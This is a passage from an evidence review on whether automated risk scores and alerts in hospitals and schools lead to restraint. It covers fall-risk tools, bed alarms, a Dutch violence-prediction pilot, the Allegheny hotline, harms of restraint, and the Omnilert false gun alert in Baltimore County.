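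A lower restraint rate can also hide a change from one kind of restraint to another. Lee and colleagues describe an emergency department that let nurses start medication under a standard procedure. The average time to the first dose fell from 43 minutes to under five, and restraint use fell from 9% to 4.8%. In a children's emergency department, the average time in physical restraint fell from 173 to 71 minutes after staff adopted a care pathway for agitation, and prolonged restraint stopped once droperidol, a fast-acting sedative, became available.

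Some of these patients may have wanted the medication and avoided a frightening experience. Others may have been given a drug that restricted them just as much as straps would have. Hospitals can't tell these outcomes apart by counting only mechanical restraint, so they also need to record injections and whether the patient agreed to them.

### Fall-risk scores

Morris, Haines and colleagues (2021) tested fall prediction more directly in *Divesting from a Scored Hospital Fall Risk Assessment Tool (FRAT)*, randomly assigning hospitals either to continue scoring patients or to replace the score with clinical reasoning. Hospitals that continued scoring had 3.84 falls per 1,000 bed days, compared with 3.11 in those that stopped. After adjustment for each hospital's earlier fall rate, stopping was associated with 22% fewer falls (95% confidence interval 5% to 36%).

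The trial lasted only three months, so it is safer to conclude that dropping the score did no harm than that dropping it prevented falls. *Interventions to reduce falls in hospitals* reports a second trial, in which nine hospital units stopped using a scored tool over ten months. Staff saved time and the fall rate did not change, which also suggests that dropping a score does no harm.

Pairing a risk score with preventive measures does not guarantee a benefit either. In the 6-PACK programme, nurses use a fall-risk tool and then choose from six preventive measures for each patient. Barker, Morello and colleagues tested the programme on 24 Australian wards and found that it did not reduce falls. *The use and predictive performance of the Peninsula Health Falls Risk Assessment* reports that a widely used score predicted falls poorly across 25 care homes, and warns that the score may be keeping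 some residents from getting preventive help.

Under current UK guidance, hospitals should stop using fall-risk prediction tools for patients aged 65 or over, and for those aged 50 to 64 whom a clinician judges to be at higher risk because of an underlying condition. In *Falls Risk Assessment Tools for Hospitals*, Morris, Jones and colleagues describe a trial of a prevention programme that follows this advice and does not use a score to decide which of these patients need help.

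### Bed and chair alarms

A bed alarm can fail if nobody arrives in time, even though it does not depend on a forecast. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which 52% of activations were false alarms and staff took an average of 65 seconds to reach the patient if no nurse was already in the room.

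A trial published in 2012 tested whether increasing the use of bed alarms reduced falls among 27,672 patients on 16 units of a hospital in the United States. Half the units received training and technical support to use the alarms, and the other units had alarms but were not encouraged to use them. Alarm use reached 64 days per 1,000 patient-days on the first group of units and about 2 on the others. The change in fall rates did not differ between the two groups (risk ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.53), nor did the number of patients whom staff physically restrained.

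Pu and colleagues instead reduced the use of alarms on 18 wards in Melbourne. A committee of managers and clinicians decided beforehand that alarms would have to prevent at least two falls per 1,000 bed days to justify their cost and the disturbance to patients. The researchers randomly assigned wards to use few alarms or none, and to make the change in different months.

Wards that reduced alarms had an estimated 0.22 more falls per 1,000 bed days than under normal use, and the upper limit of the estimate was just within the committee's margin of two. Wards assigned to eliminate alarms had an estimated 0.90 more falls, with an upper limit of 3.68, so a harmful increase remains possible. Many wards missed their target. Those assigned to eliminate alarms had no alarm use in only 29 of their 45 monthly records.

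Patients on those wards reported less sleep disturbance from alarms. In weekly checks, about 1% of patients were physically restrained under all three conditions. Restraint was too rare for the trial to detect a small change, but there is no sign that nurses used belts to replace the alarms they lost.

Hospitals continue to use alarms for reasons other than evidence that they work. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls* cites a study of 57 US hospitals in which 36% of patients had an alarm, and whether a patient had one depended more on the unit's custom than on the patient's risk. *Alarm with care* suggests a financial reason. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, do not pay for injuries from falls in hospital and penalise hospitals with many such injuries. Hospitals have relied more on alarms since those rules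 began.

### Machine-learning alerts

A search of PubMed, the main index of medical research, found no trial published since the start of 2025 that gave staff a machine-learning alert for violence or agitation and measured restraint as an outcome. The Yale emergency model and PRIME have produced scores only for past patients.

The checklist trials are a poor substitute for trials of software. The Swiss researchers suggest that rating every patient twice a day may itself have made staff more alert and careful, and software removes that step. If the benefit came from watching and discussing patients, software could predict violence better than the checklist and still prevent less of it.

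A useful trial would randomly assign wards to have an alert, a trained response team, both, or neither. This would show whether an alert adds anything to a trained team's response, and whether an alert without a team leads to more restraint. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in restraint from 1.1% to 0.8% of emergency visits, researchers would need about 16,000 visits in each group they compare, and more if they randomise whole departments. They should count holding, straps, forced injections and seclusion separately, and someone who does not know which wards have the alert should check the records.

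## What staff do with alerts in practice

The ward trials mostly tested checklists and alarms. There is little evidence on how staff use scores that software produces during a patient's stay, and the best of it comes from researchers who observed or interviewed staff. Staff in these studies mostly compared a score with what they already believed, and often kept their own view when the two differed. That can protect a calm patient from a false alert, but staff can keep their view without going to see him again.

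### Scores at the morning handover

*Doubt or punish* (Carboni, Wehrens and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-month pilot in two acute clinics of a Dutch psychiatric hospital. The first clinic had three closed wards of eight to ten rooms each, which shared four isolation cells, and took all the area's involuntary admissions. The second took patients who were less aggressive but not yet stable enough to go home. Carboni observed the clinics for 50 hours, at handovers and in the nurses' station, and interviewed the data scientist who led the pilot.

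The data scientist had taken a model that predicted violence over two weeks and used nurses' notes to retrain it for the next 24 hours. The new version was meant to replace the BVC. By her account, managers chose violence as the subject mostly because the original model was available. Each morning before handover, the clinics received a spreadsheet that ranked their patients by a score from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a risk of violence. Nurses and psychiatrists were meant to discuss the scores when deciding who needed a consultation or a change of treatment.

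The scores played no part in those decisions. In the first days, a nurse remarked at the end of a handover that two patients ranked strangely high, and that one of them simply spent a lot of time in his room. The nurse later compared a day's spreadsheet with the handover notes and found that the top-ranked patient had asked to be kept apart from the group, a request the nurse thought had nothing to do with violence. He suspected that the program was picking up the word "aggressive" in the phrase "not aggressive".

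In a sense, the nurses were checking the scores against their own independent knowledge of the patients. They talked briefly with every patient each morning and judged aggression by how a person differed from his usual self, for example in his breathing or muscle tension. A raised voice might mean a threat in one patient and low blood sugar in another. But when a score differed from their own assessment, staff assumed the score was wrong, and Carboni and colleagues do not describe anyone going back to a patient because of a score. Staff would therefore have dismissed a correct warning about a patient they had misjudged.

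At the final evaluation, the data scientist revealed that the program had flagged more than 500 patient-days on which nurses had given a BVC score below 3, the score at which staff should plan for an attack. That is five or six extra alerts a day across the two clinics. Carboni and colleagues treat these alerts as false positives and as cases where nurses would not have intervened. The data don't establish either claim. The researchers did not examine whether the program was wrong, so some of these patients may have become violent. Nurses may also have been paying some of them extra attention already, since a BVC score of 1 or 2 calls for preventive measures.

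### Scores that nurses could change

Nurses also had a low opinion of the BVC. Some refused to fill it in, and others described it as a box-ticking exercise with a lot of copying and pasting. They scored patients at the end of the shift, when they had usually already dealt with the behaviour. A patient who had threatened someone might by then have spent time in his room or in an isolation cell, so a high score often reflected an episode that was over.

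In a mid-term evaluation, one nurse described a patient who would sometimes kick a door or throw an ashtray on the floor. Together these acts gave him a BVC score of 6, at which the hospital's protocol required staff to isolate him. The nurses saw them as separate acts of rebellion rather than a growing danger. They gave him medication, but also went back and changed the score.

This is the study's clearest example of staff questioning a score that indicated a restrictive measure. Their judgement seems to have spared the man isolation, though not medication. But the record no longer showed the score that matched his behaviour, and anyone who later trains or tests a program on such records will be using altered scores. The comparison with the 500 patient-days has the same weakness, because nurses may have lowered some BVC scores to below 3. Nurses cannot lower a score that a program calculates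 unless the hospital gives them a way to override it.

### Unreported incidents and the word "colleague"

To train the program, the data scientist matched the notes on each patient with whether that patient had an incident report during the shift. The program treated each note as a "bag of words", using the words but not their order. A random forest then learned which words tended to go with a report.

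Nurses rarely filed incident reports. Carboni saw one nurse return to the station after a new patient had spat in his face, say it was disgusting, and carry on with his paperwork. The training data therefore contained notes about hitting and throwing with no matching incident report, and the data scientist complained that the model could not interpret them. The researchers thought that avoiding paperwork was only part of the reason. Staff were often unsure whether an act such as hitting a window was aggression or ordinary anger, and they knew that telling a psychiatrist about a risk could lead to a forced injection or an isolation cell.

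A different problem was that some of the predictive words describe what staff did, so the score partly reflects caution that nurses have already shown. One was "colleague", probably because nurses take a colleague with them when they approach an aggressive patient. Others were "emergency medications" and "offered", which probably referred to offers of medication. If a nurse takes a colleague along on Monday purely as a precaution and writes this down, the patient may rank higher on Tuesday even though nothing happened, and a nurse who has never met him could take the ranking as new evidence.

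Carboni and colleagues attribute the number of people the program flagged to tuning, the developer's adjustments to how readily a program raises an alert. The data scientist worried much more about failing to flag patients who would become violent than about flagging patients who would not. Missing incident reports probably do not explain why the program flagged so many people. If notes about hitting often have no incident attached, a model will tend to give hitting little weight as a sign of violence, which should lower its scores.

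### Whether early warnings lead to punishment

Carboni and colleagues distinguish precaution from pre-emption. Precaution means acting on warning signs before a situation gets worse, such as giving more sedation to a patient who has been raising his voice. Pre-emption means acting before there are any signs, such as sedating a patient because a program flagged him.

From this they argue that a program like the one in the pilot brings punitive attitudes with it. A score is only useful if it identifies people whom nurses have not already noticed. Nurses decide what to do by asking why a patient is behaving as they are, but a patient who has not yet done anything gives them no behaviour to explain. The score also comes without reasons, so nurses can only accept or reject it. If they accept it, the program can work as promised only if staff sedate or otherwise punish people earlier and more often,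 which the nurses in the pilot refused to do.

The last step of the argument is the weakest, because staff can respond to an early warning by sitting down with the patient. In the Melbourne trial, nurses who received recommendations along with a score reassured patients more and gave less as-needed medication. The argument fits the Dutch hospital better, because its protocol already tied the highest BVC scores to isolation. Some staff there were uneasy about isolation and hoped that earlier warnings would let them phase it out. Carboni and colleagues expect that phasing it out would probably lead to more sedation.

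The researchers say that different tuning, with nurses involved, might have produced less strange results. A higher threshold would have cut the number of alerts, and a program that takes word order into account could handle "not aggressive" correctly. But tuning cannot supply records of incidents that nobody reported, and without those records a developer cannot tell whether the remaining alerts are any better. Tuning also would not show nurses why a particular patient received a given score.

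The pilot covered one hospital and had no comparison group. Carboni and colleagues do not count uses of restraint, sedation or isolation before and during the pilot. One senior psychiatrist was defensive when Carboni pointed out that staff were not using the scores, so some people in the clinics may have disagreed with her account.

### Duke's response nurse

In the Dutch pilot, everyone at the handover received the scores, and nobody had to act on them. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, part of Duke University in North Carolina, designed a system for general hospital patients that instead pages a nurse on a team specialising in behavioural emergencies. The nurse reviews the patient's chart and makes a bedside assessment "as needed".

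A nurse who goes to the bedside can find out that the patient is frightened, in pain or asleep, while rereading the chart does not provide an independent check. The team also receives an alert when a patient has already met the definition of an emergency. By then, staff may have ordered restraint, and the nurse's visit can at most shorten it.

The developers used records of 310,873 hospital stays between 2017 and 2021. They counted a stay as a behavioural emergency if staff had ordered restraint for violent behaviour, ordered a medical hold (which stops a patient from leaving), or combined another restraint order with an antipsychotic drug. This definition covered 1.69% of stays. Like the Yale model, the program learns from staff decisions.

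Duke's team tested this outcome label against other evidence, which few others have done. For May to November 2022, they compared 203 emergencies identified from orders with 506 that clinicians had documented in their notes, and had two doctors judge 31 cases. Precision was 90% and sensitivity was 36%. Those figures are consistent with about 183 of the 203 sets of orders matching a documented emergency, and about 320 documented emergencies leading to no such orders. Staff may have calmed many of those patients by talking. They may also have given some a sedative, since the label did not count an antipsychotic without a restraint order.

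A model trained on this label therefore learns to recognise the minority of emergencies that end in restraint or a hold, and may miss patients whose distress staff usually handle in other ways. The 90% figure does not prove that the restraint was necessary, because the clinicians who order restraint may also write the matching note.

Ratliff, Tang and colleagues reported in a 2023 conference abstract, *Predicting Behavioral Emergencies in the Hospital*, that the model's results were still pending. The institute's page describes a later pilot at Duke University Hospital, after which the team planned to evaluate restraint, antipsychotic drugs, length of stay and injuries to staff. The page gives no results for these. The team was right to include drugs as well as restraint. A record of how often nurses went to the bedside would be just as valuable.

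### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The most direct evidence on whether experienced staff notice a wrong score comes from outside health care and is several years old. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide whether to investigate reports of child neglect or mistreatment. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scored each case from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation.

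Some of the scores were wrong because a fault in the database queries fed zeros into the program for parts of families' histories. Nobody knew this at the time. It would be unethical to give workers wrong scores on purpose as an experiment, but the researchers were later able to recalculate the scores and compare them with the ones workers had seen.

| Cases | Share that workers sent for investigation |
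|---|---|
| All cases | About 45% |
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Score shown 11–15, correct or too high | About 30% |
| Score shown 11–15, but too low | Almost 60% |

Workers clearly did not follow the scores blindly, and they were especially good at spotting cases where the program had underestimated the risk. When social workers visited these families, they opened a case for more than half, compared with 15% of the other families with displayed scores between 11 and 15.

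Workers did less well with scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers clearly corrected for these errors only at the top of the scale, and even there they investigated 57% of the families mistakenly given the mandatory label. Many of the errors were small, so some of those investigations were probably justified. Still, the asymmetry matters for restraint, because a score that is too high could lead staff to hold or sedate a calm person. People who fear missing a danger may look harder for signs that a low score is wrong than for signs that a high one is.

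Hotline workers also had advantages that ward staff often lack. They had the access and time to check the original records, which did not contain the errors. They had learned to make these decisions before the program existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. If a worker mistakenly decided to investigate, someone else visited and assessed the family before the agency went further, whereas a nurse who restrains a patient because of a false alert harms the patient immediately.

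### Interviews in English psychosis services

Whiting, Glogowska and colleagues (2026), in *Use of a violence risk prediction tool (Oxford Mental Illness and Violence)*, studied a tool that staff accepted much more readily. The tool, OxMIV, uses 16 facts about a person, such as age and previous drug misuse, to estimate the percentage risk of violence over the next 12 months, and rates that risk as low or increased. Two services in Oxfordshire and Buckinghamshire for people with a first episode of psychosis added it to their electronic records in July 2020, without instructions on how to respond to a score.

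Clinicians used the tool 141 times in a year, covering about 65% of new assessments. Each time, they recorded whether they had already identified needs related to violence, and in 51 cases they had. They found the tool helpful in most cases, whether or not it changed their view of the risk. In interviews with 20 clinicians, an important reason for accepting the tool was that it matched their own judgement.

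The English clinicians welcomed a score that agreed with them, and the Dutch nurses dismissed scores that did not, so both groups judged the scores by their own opinions. A score's popularity is therefore a poor sign of its value, because a clinician who is wrongly afraid of a patient will also find a tool helpful when it confirms the fear. OxMIV could do that fairly often, since in an earlier test it rated about a third of the people who did not become violent as at increased risk.

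The scores had little effect on care. About one in five of the highest-risk patients received extra support after the assessment, such as help with substance misuse. Whiting and colleagues conclude that the tool needs links to treatment to reduce violence. The clinicians they interviewed supported this, as long as the guidance remained a suggestion.

The researchers also interviewed nine patients and three carers. None would have objected to taking part in such an assessment, and they most wanted it to lead to something helpful. But the researchers struggled to find patients with direct experience of the tool or a serious history of violence, so the interviews largely missed the people most likely to receive a high score. The study tracked changes to care plans, not restraint. The tool also forecasts risk over the coming year, which puts much less pressure on staff than an alert about tonight.

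### Fall alerts at Emory

When an alert warns that a patient is about to get out of bed, staff have no time to discuss it. Emory Healthcare (2025), a hospital group in the US state of Georgia, announced that it would install sensors from VirtuSense in eight inpatient units that year. The sensors use lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to detect movements patients make before getting up. They alert staff and notify the patient that help is on the way.

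Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026) reports that Emory extended the system to five more hospitals after a pilot unit recorded fewer falls and fewer falls with injury. Both main sources have an interest in the result. Emory's nursing and digital teams wrote the evaluation, and VirtuSense's founder described the system at an industry conference. The project also changed how nurses worked, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the sensor. By comparison, the randomised trial of ordinary bed alarms found no reduction in falls.

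The founder estimates that the system gives 30 to 60 seconds' warning before some patients rise. Staff elsewhere took 65 seconds on average to reach an unattended patient after a bed alarm. If Emory's nurses are no faster, many will arrive just after the patient has stood up, unless the recorded voice persuades him to wait. Health Data Management points to the same weakness and adds that a team needs a plan for simultaneous alerts.

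A nurse responds to this kind of alert by going to the patient, which also lets her check it, so she can hardly act without seeing him. She may then walk him to the toilet, or she may tell him to lie down and raise the bed rails to keep him there. The published account of the project covers falls and injuries, not restraint, and a fall rate alone cannot distinguish between these responses, because patients who never leave their beds rarely fall.

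### A critical account from nurses

In *AI Comes for Nursing*, Wells and Park (2026) argue that hospitals are adopting AI rapidly and haphazardly, and often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for an error. They wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is critical of the AI industry, and drew on focus groups with nurses, workshops and industry sources.

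Their report opens with an invented nurse, Susan, whose shift is based on the combined experiences of real nurses. While she is checking on a patient, a "virtual nurse", whose name and location she never learns, instructs her to go to another room because the patient there is at risk of falling. An alert about one patient can interrupt the care of another, and this effect is easy to overlook in studies of a single alert.

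Wells and Park do not say what Susan did in the second room. They set out to show how AI changes nurses' work and who gains power from it, and because Susan is a composite character, her story cannot show how often anything happens. Their inventory also excludes long-standing scoring tools with fixed criteria, a category that would include the BVC and the DASA. Their work is better evidence of what worries nurses than of whether alerts lead to restraint.

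### When scepticism might fade

The Dutch nurses rejected scores because they knew the patients. When a ward is short of staff, fewer of the people working there have that knowledge. The same clinics called in temporary workers every day, often younger people with general social work backgrounds. These workers had not met the patients and had little or no experience with aggression. Such a worker can't check a ranked list against their own knowledge of the patients. Even the permanent nurses, who disliked the BVC, could turn to its scores when they were busy and needed to understand a situation quickly. They might come to use a program's scores in the same way.

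Staff could also become less resistant as they get used to the scores. The pilot lasted three months, and the scores were in a separate spreadsheet. A permanent system could put them in the patient's record. New staff would then see the scores from their first day and might never learn to assess patients without them. But staff who see many false alerts may stop reading alerts.

For now, many nurses are wary of AI in general. In a survey described in eMarketer's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains*, 83% of nurses who use AI said its answers were rarely, or only sometimes, accurate enough to use without double-checking. Nearly half of nurses had received no training in using it at work. These responses were not about risk alerts, and a wrong answer to a factual question is easier to catch than a wrong forecast. Experts at an American Nurses Association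 meeting in April 2026 still named over-reliance on AI as a risk, according to HIT Consultant.

Half of England's mental health trusts have used Oxevision, a camera system that monitors patients' movement, pulse and breathing in psychiatric wards. It does not forecast violence, but the dispute over it concerns whether staff let monitoring replace the visits it should prompt. Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry* reports that campaigners told a public inquiry into deaths in Essex that staff relied on the cameras instead of checking on people themselves, and that some patients died as a result. These are allegations, and EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* notes that the maker maintains the system has helped staff respond to safety incidents.

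Fear of blame may matter most where staff have no way to record their disagreement. In a survey reported by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of nurses whose workplaces used automated predictions said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. The question covered predictions of complications, discharge needs and other risks, and nurses unhappy with AI may have been more likely to answer. But a nurse who cannot correct a score has even more reason to follow it. Employers may also be watching. In a survey described by Diaz (2026) in *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched*, 65% of hospital nursing staff said their employers track their behaviour.

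Pressure can also come from a colleague who has seen the alert but not the patient. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a Nevada nurse, was listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman when a warning of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, appeared on the hospital's system. The nurse in charge told him to take her to a room immediately. Hart therefore received the warning as an order from a senior colleague, which is harder to question than an alert.

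Supervision does not always make people follow a program more closely. Workers at the Allegheny hotline needed approval to reject a mandatory label, but they still closed about a third of the cases with that label without an investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research in which people who were held accountable for their decisions showed less automation bias. The effect of supervision probably depends on whether supervisors ask only about ignored alerts or also about each restraint.

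## Harm to people who are restrained, and reported incidents

A false alert does little damage if a nurse responds by talking to the patient, but it can lead to serious harm if staff respond with a hold, straps or an injection. Researchers have measured the harms of restraint mostly without asking whether a prediction came before the restraint.

### Injury rates

Wong and colleagues' article on the Yale emergency model gives the highest published figure for the risk of injury from restraint, up to 37%. They cite seven works for this figure without specifying which one contains it. Judging by their titles, three mainly concern deaths, which are a poor basis for an injury rate. One reviews sedative drugs, and another reviews sensors that predict agitation in people with dementia. The other two are a general review of the adverse effects of restraint and Zun's 2003 study of complications in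 an emergency department. If the 37% came from the review of sedatives, it might count side effects of drugs rather than injuries from straps. The figure is not a sound basis for estimating how often restraint hurts people unless we know who was counted and what counted as an injury.

*Physical Harm and Death in the Context of Coercive Measures*, a systematic review, gives lower figures whose origins are clearer.

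| Setting | People restrained | Injury rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mental health trusts, 2013–2017 | 216,018 patients | 1.05% |
| One mental health trust, 1999–2001 | 280 patients in 680 incidents | 4% of incidents |
| Rehabilitation after brain injury, one year | 75 patients in 1,427 incidents | 14.7% of patients |

Much of the spread in injury rates comes from whether researchers divided by the number of restraints or the number of patients. In the brain injury service, staff restrained each of the 75 patients 19 times on average, and 11 patients, about one in seven, were hurt over the year. If each was hurt once, fewer than 1% of the restraints caused an injury. The yearly risk per patient matters more than the risk per restraint for someone whom a program flags day after day.

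All these rates depend on someone noticing an injury and writing it down, so they probably miss bruises and strains.

### Blood clots, breathing and death

A person who cannot move for hours may develop a clot in a leg vein, and the clot can travel to the lungs. The two studies of this in the systematic review had very different results. De Hert and colleagues found no clots in 170 secluded patients, although staff had also strapped down 138 of them and only 38% of the group received preventive treatment. Ishida and colleagues found clots in 21 of 181 restrained patients (11.6%), all of whom had received preventive treatment. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, because finding no clots in 170 patients suggests a true rate of about 2% at most. The teams may have looked for clots in different ways, since scanning every patient finds clots that cause no symptoms.

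*Addressing Emergency Department Care for Patients Experiencing Incarceration* reports that blood clots in the legs and lungs are significantly more common in restrained patients. Restraint may not account for the whole difference, because these patients may already be more ill or more heavily sedated than others. The paper also lists delirium and rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can damage the kidneys.

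Restraint devices can also suffocate people. Scalise, Cordasco and colleagues (2022), in *Hospital Restraints*, describe a man with Down syndrome who died of asphyxia in a restraint device at a psychiatric clinic. His body lay between the bed and the floor. Scalise and colleagues call fall prevention the main reason for restraint, so a high fall-risk score could lead staff to use devices that can cause such deaths.

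Researchers disagree about how much a restrained person's position matters. *Physical restraint within the prehospital Emergency Medical Care Environment*, a review of ambulance care, includes three experiments, with 13 to 18 participants each, in which restraint positions had no clinically important effect on the body. But Hick and colleagues, who described ten cases of restraint in 1999, concluded that struggling against restraint raises the risk of death, and advised against tying a person's wrists and ankles together behind the back. Experiments this small would be very unlikely to detect a rare fatal reaction, and laboratory volunteers are not struggling to get free. Case reports show that restraint can kill, but they leave out the people who survive it, so they cannot show how often restraint is fatal.

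### Older patients

Restraining an older person to prevent a fall may make a later fall more likely. *The Attitudes Towards the Use of Restraint and Restrictive Intervention*, a review covering acute medical and frailty wards, lists loss of muscle tone, pressure sores and contractures (joints that stiffen until they no longer straighten) as harms of restraint. A patient who has lost strength in bed is less steady when he gets up. Raised bed rails are a more immediate danger because a patient who climbs over them has further to fall.

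According to the same review, restraint can make an agitated patient more agitated. If staff then rate him on a checklist, his irritability or shouting raises his score, and the higher score may seem to confirm that they were right to restrain him.

### Patients' accounts

For *Experiences of Individuals Who Were Physically Restrained in the Emergency Department*, Wong, Ray and colleagues (2020) interviewed 25 people whom staff had restrained at two hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Those interviewed described pain, fear, loss of dignity and a sense of abandonment while strapped down. One had lain in a hallway, unable to scratch an itch, and objected to being treated "like an animal". Another said a finger broken during a hold still got stuck when it bent. One person who had been sexually abused as a child said being held down brought back the little they remembered of the abuse.

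Several participants lost trust in health care and became less willing to seek help. A person who avoids the emergency department after being restrained may arrive much sicker the next time, and hospital injury statistics will not include this harm.

Nine participants were negative about restraint, ten had mixed views, and six were positive or blamed themselves. Some accepted that staff had needed to protect people. But one participant, confused after an injection, said it would have helped to have two minutes of explanation about why the restraint was necessary and how long it would last.

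The interviews cannot show how common these experiences are. The researchers tried to reach 79 people, and 45 had a disconnected number or did not call back, so the people most alienated from the hospital may be missing. Some of the distress also began before the restraint. Seventeen of the 25 said they had not chosen to come to hospital, and the article cites research in which 61% of agitated patients felt coerced by police or ambulance staff before reaching the hospital.

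### Racial differences in restraint

In *Effects of Race and Demographics on Use of Physical Restraints*, members of the same Yale group (Wong, Whitfill and colleagues, 2021) analysed visits by adults to three emergency departments in Connecticut between 2013 and 2018. The odds of physical restraint were higher for Black patients, men, non-Hispanic patients, homeless people and people without private insurance.

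The data behind the Yale prediction model are less consistent. According to the article's table of patients, staff at the eight hospitals used to build the model ordered restraint or a sedative injection at 1.19% of visits by Black patients and 0.85% of visits by White patients. At the ninth hospital the rates were almost equal, at 1.04% and 1.08%. These rates are not adjusted for age, diagnosis or how people arrived. The article's text also swaps the table's totals for Black patients and patients of "other" race, so one of them is wrong. If the text is right, Black patients had no higher rate than White patients at any of the hospitals. The Connecticut study makes the table more believable.

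Unequal restraint can result from unequal treatment on the ward or from earlier events, such as who arrives with the police. Records of restraint orders cannot separate these causes, and software trained on them can reproduce the inequality. Wong and colleagues report an AUC above 0.90 in every racial group and take this as a sign that their model has no substantial bias. However, the model's outcome label is a staff order, so predicting any unnecessary restraint of Black patients also counts as correct. Audits of other models have also found unequal false alerts.

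### Injuries to staff and other patients

Staff who miss a warning can be badly hurt, and so can other patients, who cannot simply leave the ward. In a survey cited in *Agitation Management in the Emergency Department with Physical Restraints*, 78% of emergency clinicians had experienced violence at work in the previous year. This figure includes violence whether or not it caused injury and whether or not staff saw it coming.

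At the Michigan hospital that Simon describes, more than a third of injuries to staff involved patients with a checklist score of 0. This is a closer measure of unforeseen violence. Staff entered some of those scores late, but a tool that warned of even some of these attacks would be valuable.

Many restraints are also a response to real danger. In the three Australian psychiatric units that Daguman and colleagues studied, incidents aimed at nurses and incidents of self-harm were among the strongest predictors of coercion. Lee and colleagues note that restraint can also cause emotional distress, burnout and "moral distress", the strain of acting against one's own sense of what is right, in the staff who carry it out.

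Suppose a program flags 1,000 patients, of whom 280 would become violent, and staff restrain them all. If 1% to 4% of restraints cause injury, 10 to 40 patients are hurt, including 7 to 29 who would not have become violent. Staff also prevent up to 280 violent incidents. To judge whether restraint prevents more physical injuries than it causes, we would also need to know how many of those incidents would have injured someone, and how many a nurse could have prevented by talking. Counting only physical injuries also favours restraint, because it leaves out fear and lost trust, which probably affect many more than 4% of the people restrained.

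### Alerts in restraint records

Public records make it hard to tell whether staff have restrained a patient because of an automated alert that nobody checked. An investigator would need to know when the alert came, who assessed the patient after it arrived and what they found. Even detailed restraint records may leave this out.

In the Australian units, nurses logged 2,955 de-escalation events over 324 days. The researchers analysed 46 features of these events, including the shift, the number of nurses involved, the target of the incident and the apparent purpose of the behaviour. None was an automated alert. This omission is reasonable if the units had no such software, but if they later bought some, a log of this kind would not record its influence.

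The data on outcomes came from other systems. Seclusion and physical restraint are recorded in standard reports that the law requires, injuries in the incident system, and injections in the medication system. To find out whether alerts led to restraint, a hospital would have to match all of these with the software's record of when it sent each alert.

The time of the restraint also matters, because without a reliable record of it nobody can tell whether a score came before or after the restraint. The Yale researchers discarded the variable "time to restraint" because 98% of visits had no value for it. Most visits involved no restraint, so the missing values do not prove that record-keeping was poor. With checklists, the order can also be unclear when nurses enter scores late or change them.

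Public incident databases depend on what reaches the press. The AI Incident Database has a page on *Taki Allen*, a school pupil who spoke to reporters after police searched him over a false alarm. But a patient on a locked ward may never learn that a program flagged him, and confidentiality limits what the hospital can disclose. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that no patient has been restrained after being flagged.

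### Automated alerts in schools

Schools are more open to public scrutiny, and automated alerts there have led to people losing their freedom. Fortune (2025) reports that the safety programme in Polk County, a Florida school district, received nearly 500 alerts over four years from Gaggle, software that monitors pupils' activity on school accounts. The alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under a state law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation. Some of those children may have been in serious danger, and others may have written a joke or a song lyric. The count alone is not enough to tell which cases were which, or how carefully anyone assessed each child first.

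A much better documented case occurred in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. Omnilert, a program that searches images from school cameras for guns, flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil, after football practice. Police with guns drawn handcuffed and searched him outside Kenwood High School and found only a crisp packet.

Several people had already reviewed the alert. The timeline below comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except for the company's part, which its spokesperson described to The Baltimore Banner.

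- 7:04 p.m.: the program raised an alert. The company's monitoring team looked at the image, thought it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it to the school system within seconds.
- 7:05–7:06 p.m.: the school system's director of school safety, a safety manager and a facilitator from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- 7:17 p.m.: the school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after hours, that officer called the local precinct.
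- 7:23 p.m.: the first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The first human check repeated the program's mistake, and the second corrected it 11 minutes before the principal raised the alarm again. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated why the correction failed to stop the response. According to The Baltimore Banner, 15 people had received the notification, five in the school system and ten in the police. The principal opened the text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. Zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation, which came as another text. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after police reported clearing the grounds.

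Cancelling the alert ended the response inside the system, but someone could still report it by phone. Officers received the warning as a report of a person with a weapon. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general also warned that the school system loses control of alert notifications once police are involved.

The review process had usually worked. Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts the school system had received since 2023 required a call to the police. In Charles County, another Maryland school district that uses Omnilert, alerts go only to the security team, so fewer people can act on an alert without knowing that someone has dismissed it.

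The inspector general found no racial bias because the software analyses objects and movement and does not consider race. That reasoning is incomplete, because a program can make more errors about one group without using race as an input. Only error rates by race, measured over many alerts, could show whether the software is biased. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes race played a part. His grandfather also questions whether the principal would have called the police about White pupils, which testing the software could not show.

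Allen and three other pupils sued the company, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. According to the *Omnilert* page of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the pupils, their complaint alleges that officers ordered all four to their knees and handcuffed them, and that the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert without checking that the alert was still active. No court has ruled on these claims. After the incident, the company and the school system said the technology had worked as intended.

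### Differences between the school case and a ward

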